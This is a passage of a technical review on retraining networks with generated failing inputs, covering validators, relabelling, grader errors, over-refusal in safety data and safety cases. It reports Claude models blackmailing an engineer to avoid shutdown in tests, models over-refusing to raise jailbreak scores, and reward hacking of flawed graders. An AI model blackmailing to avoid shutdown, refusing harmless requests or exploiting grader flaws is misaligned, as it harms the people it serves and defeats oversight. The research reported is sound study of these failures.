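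DeepNaqqal improves on the older validators mainly by rejecting fewer valid images. When DeepXplore was the held-out generator, DeepNaqqal agreed with people on 84% of DeepXplore's digits, compared with 16% for SelfOracle and 11% for DAIV, which both judge an image by how well a generative model rebuilds it. DeepNaqqal also needs few labels. With a tenth of the training images, roughly 35 for MNIST, its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST and 3.3 on house numbers.

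Maryam and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the pictures that DeepNaqqal accepted, so DeepNaqqal's effect on repair is unknown. DeepNaqqal also uses Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity, under which a readable picture is valid even if its label is wrong.

Text validators can do better on labels by comparing each sentence with its seed. AEON, the validator of Huang and colleagues, measures the similarity of the two sentences as a whole and of the few words around each change, because one changed word barely affects the average over a long sentence:

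$$\text{score}=0.1\times\text{lowest local}+0.2\times\text{average local}+0.7\times\text{whole sentence}$$

A generator changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a film review. AEON scored the new sentence 0.58 for similarity in meaning to the original and rejected it, because the cut-off for reviews was 0.87. The sentence would have passed on AEON's second score, which measures how natural the wording is.

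Filtering with both scores lowered the share of wrong labels from 44% to 26.2%. The same improvement would lower contamination in the example of 125 failures from 64% to about 45%. If the team chose its cut-offs using the same 500 sentences, the true improvement is probably smaller. But AEON is the only validator here with evidence from retraining. Networks trained on the failures it ranked highest did better than those trained on randomly chosen ones.

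### The valid inputs that a filter discards

A filter that measures resemblance to the training data rejects the most unusual valid failures. Suppose ten of 45 valid failures are 7s with a bar through the stem, which are rare in the training set. If the filter rejects all ten, the retrained network learns nothing new about barred 7s. Losing ten valid failures at random would matter little, but the filter's accuracy would be the same in both cases.

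Even the usual way of setting a filter's cut-off rejects some genuine images. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-offs of DeepKNN and PixelCNN++ so that 95% of ordinary test images would pass. The other 5% are genuine images that look unusual, and many of them are likely to be hard to classify.

Unusual failures may not be the most useful ones for retraining. In Berend's experiment, retraining on failures that resembled the training data repaired more errors than retraining on randomly chosen ones, though the test failures may also have resembled the training data. Developers can check a filter with little effort by running it on genuine images. If it rejects 30% of the images that the network gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, it is discarding the kind of example that the network needs.

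### Giving inputs new labels

Relabelling keeps the unusual inputs and corrects the wrong labels. Huang and colleagues paid a total of £300 to have three people judge each of 500 sentences, or 60p a sentence. At that rate, labelling all 3,262 of their failures would have cost about £2,000. The price included questions about meaning and wording that a developer who only wants labels could skip. However, two specialists had to judge 87 of the 500 sentences again. The first judges had found 21 of these very hard or had given three different answers, and for the other 66 they had chosen a new label while saying that the meaning had hardly changed.

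Correcting the labels removes the harm but may not do much to repair the network. A 1 that has turned into a 7 counts as a failure only because it is still labelled 1. Once it is relabelled 7, it becomes an example that the network already classifies correctly. In the set of 125, the repair still has to come mostly from the 45 valid failures.

Some pictures have no single right label. If six of ten people read a digit as a 7 and four read it as a 1, a soft label records both answers, as 0.6 and 0.4. The loss then becomes

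$$L=-\sum_y q_y\log f_y$$

where *q<sub>y</sub>* is the share of people who chose label *y* and *f<sub>y</sub>* is the network's confidence in it. Recall the region with 40 genuine 7s and 60 added pictures labelled "1", where the ideal network answered "1" with 60% confidence. With soft labels of 0.6 and 0.4 on the added pictures, the 7s have a weight of 40 + 36 = 76 and the 1s have 24, so the ideal network answers "7" with 76% confidence.

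DeepXplore labels generated inputs by a majority vote among several networks, which takes less work than labelling them by hand. The vote works when one network makes a mistake that the others avoid, but if most of the networks make the same mistake, it mislabels the inputs that would have corrected them.

### Teaching the network to reject invalid inputs

A blank square has no right label, soft or otherwise, but it can still teach a network to be unsure. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) added a collection *O* of irrelevant images to the training and penalised the network for preferring any class when it saw one:

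$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\in O}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big]$$

*K* is the number of classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is lowest when every class gets the same confidence, which is 10% each for digits. After training, the developer can set the system to give no answer when its highest confidence is below a cut-off such as 50%. A later paper, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), separates the two kinds of image using a score computed from the network's raw outputs, without forcing equal confidences.

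If developers use a validator's rejected pictures as the outliers, the validator's mistakes do less damage than wrong labels would. Suppose a region contains ten genuine 7s, and the developer adds 30 pictures that look like them. If the 30 are labelled "1", the ideal network outputs "1" with 75% confidence. If they are used as outliers with the same weight, each adds a tenth of its weight to every digit. The digit 7 then has 10 + 3 = 13 of the total weight of 40, and every other digit has 3. The network still ranks "7" first, with 32.5% confidence, but gives no answer if the cut-off is 50%. Adding equal weight to every digit never changes which digit has the most, so this mistake reduces coverage but causes no wrong answers. In a system that has to act on every input, such as one that steers a car, giving no answer is useful only if something else can take over.

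Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary images from outside the task as outliers. Failing inputs usually lie closer to the genuine data than those images do, so it may be harder to train the network to reject them without also lowering its confidence on valid inputs.

### Better inputs from the start

Developers can also try to make the generator produce fewer invalid inputs, rather than filtering or relabelling them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues added a validator's score to the quantity that the generator maximizes, so that each small change to an image is a compromise between causing an error and staying close to the training data. On MNIST, the share of images that people judged valid rose by two or three percentage points for three generators and stayed at 99% for a fourth. On driving images, the share rose from 75% to 85% for the one generator with room for improvement. The method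 needs gradients, so it does not work with Sinvad, which produced by far the most invalid images.

The work with the best retraining evidence is *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, the 2024 study of city streets and the surface of Mars. On city streets, its tool, DESIGNATE, works like this:

1. The search chooses a position and direction for the camera car. The simulator draws the view and a map that labels every pixel as car, road, building and so on.
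2. An image-generating network, trained on real street photographs and their maps, turns the new map into a realistic picture.
3. DESIGNATE discards the picture if it contains no cars, if cars fill 40% or more of it, or if the camera car is off the road. It also discards the picture if the tested network does much better on the raw simulator image, because the realistic version has then probably lost something that the map shows.
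4. The search favours scenes on which the tested network does badly and which differ from those already found. It combines and alters the best ones, and repeats the process for 100 rounds.

The team retrained the networks ten times with each method's images and tested them on real pictures. The score is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels the network correctly marks as car divided by the number that either the network or the correct map marks as car. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 90, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/110, or 0.73. For Mars, the score is an average over the kinds of ground. The table gives medians.

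| Images added for retraining | City streets | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| None, original network | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, 100 more epochs | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Realistic images of random scenes | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Raw simulator images found by search | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DESIGNATE without the search for variety | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| DeepJanus, raw simulator images | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus, realistic images | 0.86 | 0.50 |

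On city streets, DESIGNATE gained eight points, searching with raw simulator images gained four, and extra training alone gained two. On Mars, where the simulator was cruder, raw images did slightly worse than extra training alone, and making the images realistic added seven points.

Without the search for variety, realistic images did no better on streets than raw ones, and DeepJanus gained nothing from the added realism. DeepJanus tends to find scenes with distant cars only a few pixels wide. The image-generating network's training photographs contained no such cars, and the team reports that the network removed them. The map would still mark a car there, so making images realistic can create wrong labels.

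On street images, the largest gains came on the hardest images. The lower quartile, the score that a quarter of the test images fell below, rose from 0.62 to 0.80. On Mars images, the lower quartile also rose, from 0.26 to 0.38, but the upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, so the network got worse on some images it had handled well. Extra training without the added images lowered the upper quartile further, to 0.63, so the added images probably did not cause the drop.

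A generator can also target the kinds of input a network will receive in use. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) describe *DeepAtash*, a generator that searches for failures with a chosen combination of features. If users tend to write digits with thick strokes that lean to the left, for example, a developer might search for failures with those features. DeepAtash found up to 29 times as many failures of the chosen kind as the team's comparison method. Fine-tuning on them significantly improved networks on inputs with those features and, to the team's surprise, on ordinary inputs.

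A follow-up, *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024), replaces part of the slow simulation with a faster model. The method found up to 60 times as many targeted failures as its baseline, and fine-tuning on them significantly improved the driving system. This fits the earlier evidence that gains carry over best to inputs that resemble the added ones. But targeting does not check labels, so a developer would still need to validate the failures it finds.

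### How many inputs to add

The right number of generated inputs to add depends on what share of them are valid. If a developer accepts 100 invalid inputs in the training data, the developer also gets only 56 valid failures at 64% contamination, but about 190 at 35%. With a validator that was right 96% of the time on both valid and invalid inputs, the number would be 1,350. A fixed limit, such as a tenth of the original training set, doesn't adjust for this share. DESIGNATE exceeded that limit on city streets, where it supplied about 720 images for a training set of 2,975, and still gave the best result.

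A developer who cannot clean the inputs can give each one less weight in the loss. If every added input counts α times as much as an original one, the mixture formula becomes

$$f_y^{*}(x)=\frac{n\,p(x)\,P(y|x)+\alpha\,m\,q(x)\,Q(y|x)}{n\,p(x)+\alpha\,m\,q(x)}$$

In the region with 40 genuine 7s and 60 pictures wrongly labelled "1", setting α = 0.5 reduces the total weight of the wrong label to 30, so the network answers "7" again. Valid failures lose little influence where genuine examples are scarce. In a region with two genuine examples and ten added ones, the added ones still outweigh the genuine ones by five to two. But wrong labels in such regions also keep their majority, so weighting protects the network only where the original data is plentiful.

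### Which inputs to choose

DeepGD, Aghababaeyan and colleagues' selection method, selects images that differ from each other and for which the network's predictions are uncertain. It measures uncertainty with the Gini score, which is one minus the sum of the squared confidences. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, and an even split between two classes gives 0.5. It measures variety with the determinant of *FF*<sup>T</sup>, where each row of the matrix *F* contains one image's features. The determinant shrinks towards zero as the rows become more alike. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.36.

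The team used DeepGD to choose 300 test images, retrained six networks on them and measured accuracy on altered versions of the test images. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points, which was 38% of the gain from training on all the altered images. Three other selection rules produced gains of 7.1 to 7.5 points, or 30% to 32%.

The choice of images may explain only a small part of these gains. On one MNIST network, every rule raised accuracy on the original test images by 10 to 11 points, about as much as adding the whole test set did. Adding 300 images seems unlikely to have that effect on a network trained on 60,000. Extra training probably contributed, but the comparison includes no network retrained without added images or with 300 random ones.

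DeepGD's rules, which favour uncertainty and variety, could also raise contamination when applied to unchecked failures. The experiment used ordinary images with correct labels. In a pool of generated failures, the inputs that leave the network most unsure include many that people cannot read either, and the inputs least like the rest include the most distorted. Developers should therefore validate or relabel the pool before selecting from it.

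Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared selection rules and ways of retraining together. They attacked some of the training images with FGSM and ordered the inputs by neuron coverage, by one of two surprise measures, or at random. They then retrained with increasing numbers of inputs. The test set contained every original test image and an attacked copy of each. The table shows each approach's best accuracy.

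| Retraining | Traffic signs, random order | Traffic signs, best rule | Natural scenes, random order | Natural scenes, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | – | 47.7% | – |
| From scratch, original and attacked images | 96.6% | 96.7% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| From existing weights, original and attacked images | 93.6% | 95.3% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| From existing weights, attacked images only | 89.8% | 89.0% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

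How the network was retrained mattered more than how the inputs were selected. Training from scratch on all the data gave the highest accuracy, and random order was never more than two points behind the best selection rule and was once slightly ahead of it. Surprise measures saved training data in one case, when a traffic-sign network was retrained from its existing weights. One measure reached 95.3% accuracy with 14,400 inputs, while random order reached 93.6% with all 36,366.

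The results also show why developers are tempted to fine-tune on failures alone. Starting from the existing weights, training on 5,000 attacked traffic signs gave about 89% accuracy, while training on 5,000 images from the mixed set gave at most 86%. But half the test images were attacked in the same way, and Durán and colleagues did not report clean accuracy separately, so the average would hide any forgetting. They also chose the best of 20 training sizes using the test set, so small differences between the rules are unreliable. With random order, fine-tuning on attacked images alone was most accurate at 3,500 of the 5,000 traffic signs and 1,500 of the 3,000 natural scenes. FGSM's small changes rarely affect the right label, so adding more failures can stop helping even when nearly all of them are valid.

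## Do the same problems arise when language models are trained on generated failing prompts?

A language model produces a whole answer rather than one of ten digits. Developers who want to repair it must therefore decide what a good answer looks like, as well as which prompts to train on. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Another language model writes prompts, often by altering existing ones. The developers keep those that draw bad answers, such as help with a harmful request or a false statement.
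2. A person or a model writes better answers, or an automatic grader scores several of the model's own answers.
3. The developers train the model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce the better answers, while reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. They test the model on other prompts.

The model can overfit to one style of prompt, as image classifiers overfit to one distortion. The expected answers and the scores can also be wrong.

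### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests that put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something unethical such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude models sometimes took the unethical option. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away.

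The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. Every transcript showed the right behaviour, so wrong labels do not explain the small gain.

To improve the answers, the team then added instructions about honesty, accepted rules and human oversight to the prompt while generating them, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers made the same choices but explained the reasons for them. In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma instead of the model and asks for advice. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. A token in the table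 is a word or part of a word.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right actions with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |
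| Advice to users, rewritten | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests, training on the small set of advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. In a broader automated audit of behaviour, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment on the audit's measures, while the model trained on the advice had the best overall result of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

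They also point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

The advice worked even though advising a user is quite unlike acting as an agent with access to company email. This seems to conflict with the results on images, where gains carried over best to images that resembled the added ones. But the similarity that matters may be in the reasoning shown in the answers, since the situation alone did little: advice without the final rewriting left the rate at 19%. The team says it does not fully understand why its methods work.

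Other training material that was very different from the tests also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In reinforcement learning, adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat prompts made the test results improve slightly faster.

### Gains on tests the researchers had not seen

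Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, included hidden tests in their experiment from the start. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. They tried to fix ten failures in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. For each attempt, an agent designed a training method and its data, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts), but it never saw the test prompts.

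The team measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{best possible score}-\text{score before}}$$

If a method raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.8 and the maximum is 1, it has closed 60% of the gap. According to an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, when the failure was agreeing with users, and 96%, when it was exploiting flaws in a scoring rule.

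For each failure, the team kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool that audits a model through open-ended conversations. The chosen methods beat the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains therefore carried over to new tests, although some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection.

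A further experiment shows how much this depended on using several benchmarks. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and received scores from a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two benchmarks the team had not used, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, also made almost no difference on average to results on the benchmarks they had not used. Choosing the best of many methods by one benchmark's score was enough to overfit to that benchmark, even though no agent could see the test prompts and memorise them.

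Models could easily raise their jailbreak scores by refusing more often. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for needless refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, and the check required 58%.

The best method for reducing deception avoided a similar overcorrection, in which a model trained to correct false statements in a prompt might learn to contradict every statement. It paired each false statement with a true one worded the same way, and trained the model to correct the false one and accept the true one.

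### Harmless prompts marked harmful

In safety training, a generated prompt can inherit the original prompt's expected response, just as other generated inputs inherit labels. Suppose a generator rewrites a harmful request and keeps "refuse" as the expected response. If the rewriting removes the harm, the prompt is a wrong-label input, and training on it teaches the model to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Conversely, if a generator tries to make a harmful request harmless and fails, training on the result as a harmless prompt teaches the model to help with harm.

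In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found many mistakes of the second kind in the hard set of OR-Bench, a collection of generated prompts that look harmful but are supposed to be harmless. The 20 people who reviewed a sample judged about 51% of the prompts harmful.

Selecting failures probably causes much of this, as it does with images. OR-Bench has 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts, and its hard set contains about 1,000 that several models refused. Suppose that 5% of the full collection were really harmful, and that models refused 80% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the others. The contamination formula shows that 51% of the refused prompts would then be harmful. The figure for the hard set is therefore a poor estimate of how many of the other 79,000 prompts are harmful.

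ORFuzz is itself a test generator for over-refusal, and it has drawn the same criticism. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on ORFuzz, report that 48% of ORFuzz's prompts use a single template that asks the model to repeat a sentence. The sentence is often harmful, so they argue that refusing is reasonable. Their generator finds the shortest phrase that makes a model refuse, builds new prompts around it, and uses several language models to remove prompts that are unsafe or ambiguous.

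In preference data, each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Another problem is that the preferred answer can be unsafe, or the rejected one safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check two widely used preference datasets. It found that the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, and that the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of pairs in HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% of all pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Some of these labels are correct, because the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators marked the safer of two answers, which could still be unsafe. But a developer who reads "preferred" as "safe" would train the model on thousands of bad examples.

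Generated data can also be fairly clean. For *ATBench* (2026), five reviewers read all 1,000 generated and filtered records of AI agents at work, and changed the safe or unsafe label on only five records. The reviewers were on the research team and were checking existing labels, so they may have missed some errors.

Over-refusal after training does not prove that labels were wrong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training made models refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful. Its explanation is that teaching a model to refuse one prompt also affects its response to similar prompts, so refusal can spread even from correctly labelled examples. Two other studies trace the spread to particular parts of the data:

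- *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) blames phrases that occur in harmful training prompts. Adding 248 harmless prompts built around those phrases reduced over-refusal more than adding about 22,000 general ones.
- *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) blames the statement of refusal in the training answers. Models that learned only the reasons for refusing made fewer needless refusals, and safety rarely suffered.

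Harmless look-alikes are thus a natural remedy. *FalseReject* (2025) supplies 16,000 of them, but each needs a good answer. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the answers from the model itself and keeps a prompt only if at least one of four attempts is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the filter discarded 9% of the prompts. If refusals were spread randomly across prompts, it would have discarded only about 0.1%. The refusals must be concentrated on certain prompts, and the filter discards the ones the model over-refuses most.

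Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, come closest to isolating the effect of labels. They trained a model on 465 pairs of answers under two sets of labels. For both sets, a language model recorded features of the prompt, such as whether it asked for steps to follow, and fixed rules turned these features into a preference between the two answers. For the first set, the language model interpreted each prompt once and used that interpretation for both answers. For the second, it interpreted the prompt separately for each answer, so the two answers could be judged under different interpretations of the same prompt.

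Over five training runs, the model refused harmless prompts 2.99 percentage points less often with the first set of labels than with the second, with no detectable difference on harmful prompts. Changing the labels alone can affect over-refusal, but the effect was small, Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory, and people did not verify either set of labels. Training also does not always increase over-refusal. With the first set of labels, the model refused 40.82% of the harmless prompts, down from 45.19% before training.

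### Graders that reward wrong answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often let an automatic grader decide which answers to reinforce. The grader compares a final answer with a stored one, runs a program against tests, or uses another language model as a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such graders. In one study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. In another, language models wrote tests to repair faulty ones, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected a reference solution. Stored answers can also be wrong. One study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries.

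The survey also reports that a language model grading mathematics accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a model under training solved 200 of 1,000 problems, this grader would accept about 168 right answers and 269 wrong ones, so 62% of the answers accepted for fine-tuning would be wrong.

Reinforcement learning copes better because it compares answers to the same prompt. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers, and training reinforces each according to how far its score *r<sub>i</sub>* lies above the group's average:

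$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Right answers still earn a reward 84% of the time and wrong ones 34%, so training favours the right ones. The gap between these rates is

$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where ρ<sup>+</sup> is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ<sup>−</sup> the share of right answers that it rejects. Here *J* is about 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random grading errors mainly slow learning while *J* is above zero, and that training makes the model worse once *J* falls below zero.

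Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short programming problems. For a random share *p* of the groups, they reversed every test result. This reverses the sign of every *A<sub>i</sub>* in the group, so on average a fraction 1 − 2*p* of the training signal remains, or 60% when *p* is 20%. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained with correct results, and with 30% reversed it scored two points lower. The uncertainty was wider than one point, so slightly larger losses are possible.

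Errors that followed a pattern did more harm. When a small language model did the grading, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 with correct tests and 0.487 before training. With a larger language model as the grader, the best score was 0.871. Plesner and colleagues ran each of these graders only once.

The greatest danger is a grading error that the model can learn to trigger. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Concentrated wrong labels also did more damage than scattered ones in image classifiers, but those classifiers learn from a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples,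 so a rare grading error can become common once the model learns to exploit it.

Kutasov and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. When they selected training transcripts using the preference model that scored answers in Claude's ordinary training, the result was worse than the fall from 22% to 15%. They suspect that the preference model's scores were a poor measure of proper behaviour in such dilemmas.

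### When the right answer depends on a policy

People can usually agree on whether a picture shows a 7, but they disagree about how to label many prompts. The people in the study by Zhang and colleagues split evenly over a request for help making a replica university degree as a prop, because half suspected fraud. Opinion was close to evenly divided on 32% of the OR-Bench prompts. A majority vote gives such a prompt a single label, which doesn't record the disagreement.

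Whether a label is correct can also depend on what it describes. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined labels that changed when it applied a different policy to existing datasets. In one dataset, annotators had judged the question and answer together, so a harmful request followed by a refusal counted as safe. Under a policy that covers only the request, the same example would be unsafe. Neither label is wrong, but mixing them in one training set would train the model on contradictory examples.

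An invalid input is therefore easier to define for a digit classifier than for a language model, where developers first need a written policy. Lyu and Rahmani's method makes that policy explicit, so if developers decide that a historical question about a sensitive topic should be answered, they can change the rule and recompute every label. The method still depends on a language model to recognise which questions are historical. It also failed to produce usable output for eight of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm.

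The written policy can even change what a model learns from correctly labelled examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them as usual. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

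## What may a safety argument claim for a retrained model?

A safety argument, or safety case, is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as evidence and a defensible argument for a claim about safety in a particular operating context. Regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require a safety case.

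*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for a network that finds road signs in a car's camera images. The car has to stop in time, so the network must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and errors in the sign's position. The argument divides the overall claim into smaller claims that each need their own evidence, such as that the requirements are right, that the data are suitable, and that the network meets the requirements in rain, fog and glare. Retraining doesn't change the requirements, but the existing test results are for a network that the car no longer uses.

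### New errors in an updated model

Engineers measure regressions with the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big(\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i \text{ and } \hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i\big)$$

Here *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is a model's answer to input *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the right answer. A negative flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a positive flip is the reverse. Accuracy changes by the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a gain of one percentage point could mean that retraining corrected the answers to 1% of the inputs and introduced no new errors, or that it corrected 9% and introduced errors on another 8%.

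Negative flips occur even without new data. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Equal accuracy means equal numbers of positive and negative flips, so up to 5.2% of the images could be negative flips. In another test, the team trained a smaller network twice. The error rate barely moved, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but the negative flip rate was 6.44%. According to *ELODI* (2022), these new errors typically include high-confidence mistakes, which a rule that rejects uncertain answers would miss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can also make a model lose its robustness on particular inputs.

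*NeuRecover* measured regressions after retraining on failures. The team held back a fifth of the training images and trained a network on the rest. They then added the held-back images that this network got wrong, and some that it got right, to the training set and trained a new network from scratch for the same number of epochs. The table gives results on separate test images, with counts calculated from the paper's average rates.

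| Images and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8 layers | 96.2% | 97.0% | 217 of 474 | 130 of 12,156 (1.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 74.6% | 76.0% | 970 of 2,542 | 825 of 7,458 (11.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 80.9% | 83.7% | 692 of 1,912 | 409 of 8,088 (5.1%) |
| Clothing, 8 layers | 90.6% | 91.1% | 333 of 945 | 283 of 9,056 (3.1%) |

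In the second row, the retrained network made 825 new errors despite a net gain of 145 correct answers. Generated inputs with wrong labels cannot be the cause, because the added images were ordinary photographs with their original labels. Much of the change may come from the new random start, but the paper reports no control network trained again without the added images to test this.

The paper's own method changes only some of the weights:

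1. It compares the network after each of its last two epochs of training, and finds the held-back images that the final epoch broke and those that it fixed.
2. It selects weights that changed a great deal in that epoch and strongly affect the broken images, leaving out those that strongly affect the fixed ones.
3. It searches for new values for the selected weights that correct failures while keeping correct answers unchanged.

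The difference between retraining and NeuRecover was clearest when the team tried to repair only one kind of mistake, cats labelled as dogs. With the 8-layer CIFAR-10 network, retraining repaired 36% of the targeted errors and broke 12.7% of all the right answers. NeuRecover repaired 12% and broke 1.8%. Both methods lowered overall accuracy by almost half a percentage point. When the team tried to repair any error it could, retraining gave higher accuracy on all nine combinations of dataset and network. It also broke fewer right answers on three of them, so localised repair does not always reduce regressions.

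Yan, Xiong and colleagues kept the whole network trainable and added a penalty for departing from the old one:

$$\lambda\sum_i\big[\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf 1(\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i)\big]\;\tfrac12\big\lVert\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i)-\phi_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here φ is a network's raw outputs, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and β gives extra weight to images that the old network classified correctly. Training with this penalty cut the negative flip rate in the repeated training from 6.44% to 2.35%, with a slightly higher error rate of 30.47%. With generated failures, the method depends on the inherited labels. If a 1 has turned into a 7 but still has the label 1, and the old network classifies it as a 7, the formula treats that answer as wrong and gives the image no extra weight.

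### Higher accuracy and more missed stop signs

Suppose a developer retrains a traffic-sign classifier and tests both versions on the same 10,000 images, 200 of which show stop signs.

| Test images | Right before | Newly right | Newly wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stop signs | 196 (98.0%) | 1 | 13 | 184 (92.0%) |
| 9,800 other signs | 9,304 (94.9%) | 300 | 148 | 9,456 (96.5%) |
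| All 10,000 | 9,500 (95.0%) | 301 | 161 | 9,640 (96.4%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 1.4 points, but missed stop signs rise from 4 to 16. If the classifier must recognise 95% of stop signs, the old version passes and the new one fails. A requirement for overall accuracy alone would favour the new version.

The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out a method developed at the University of York, gives an example in which five candidate models all meet the minimum accuracy for each class, but each is best at a different class. Developers then have to decide which errors matter most, and the answer may differ between country roads and cities.

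Even accuracy by class can hide regressions. NeuRecover reports that retraining often repaired and broke many images of the same class at once. If a classifier newly recognises ten stop signs in snow and newly misses ten in plain daylight, its score for stop signs stays the same, even though the risk on the road may have changed. Someone has to look at the new errors individually, which adds work to each update.

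### Training on a failure uses it up as evidence

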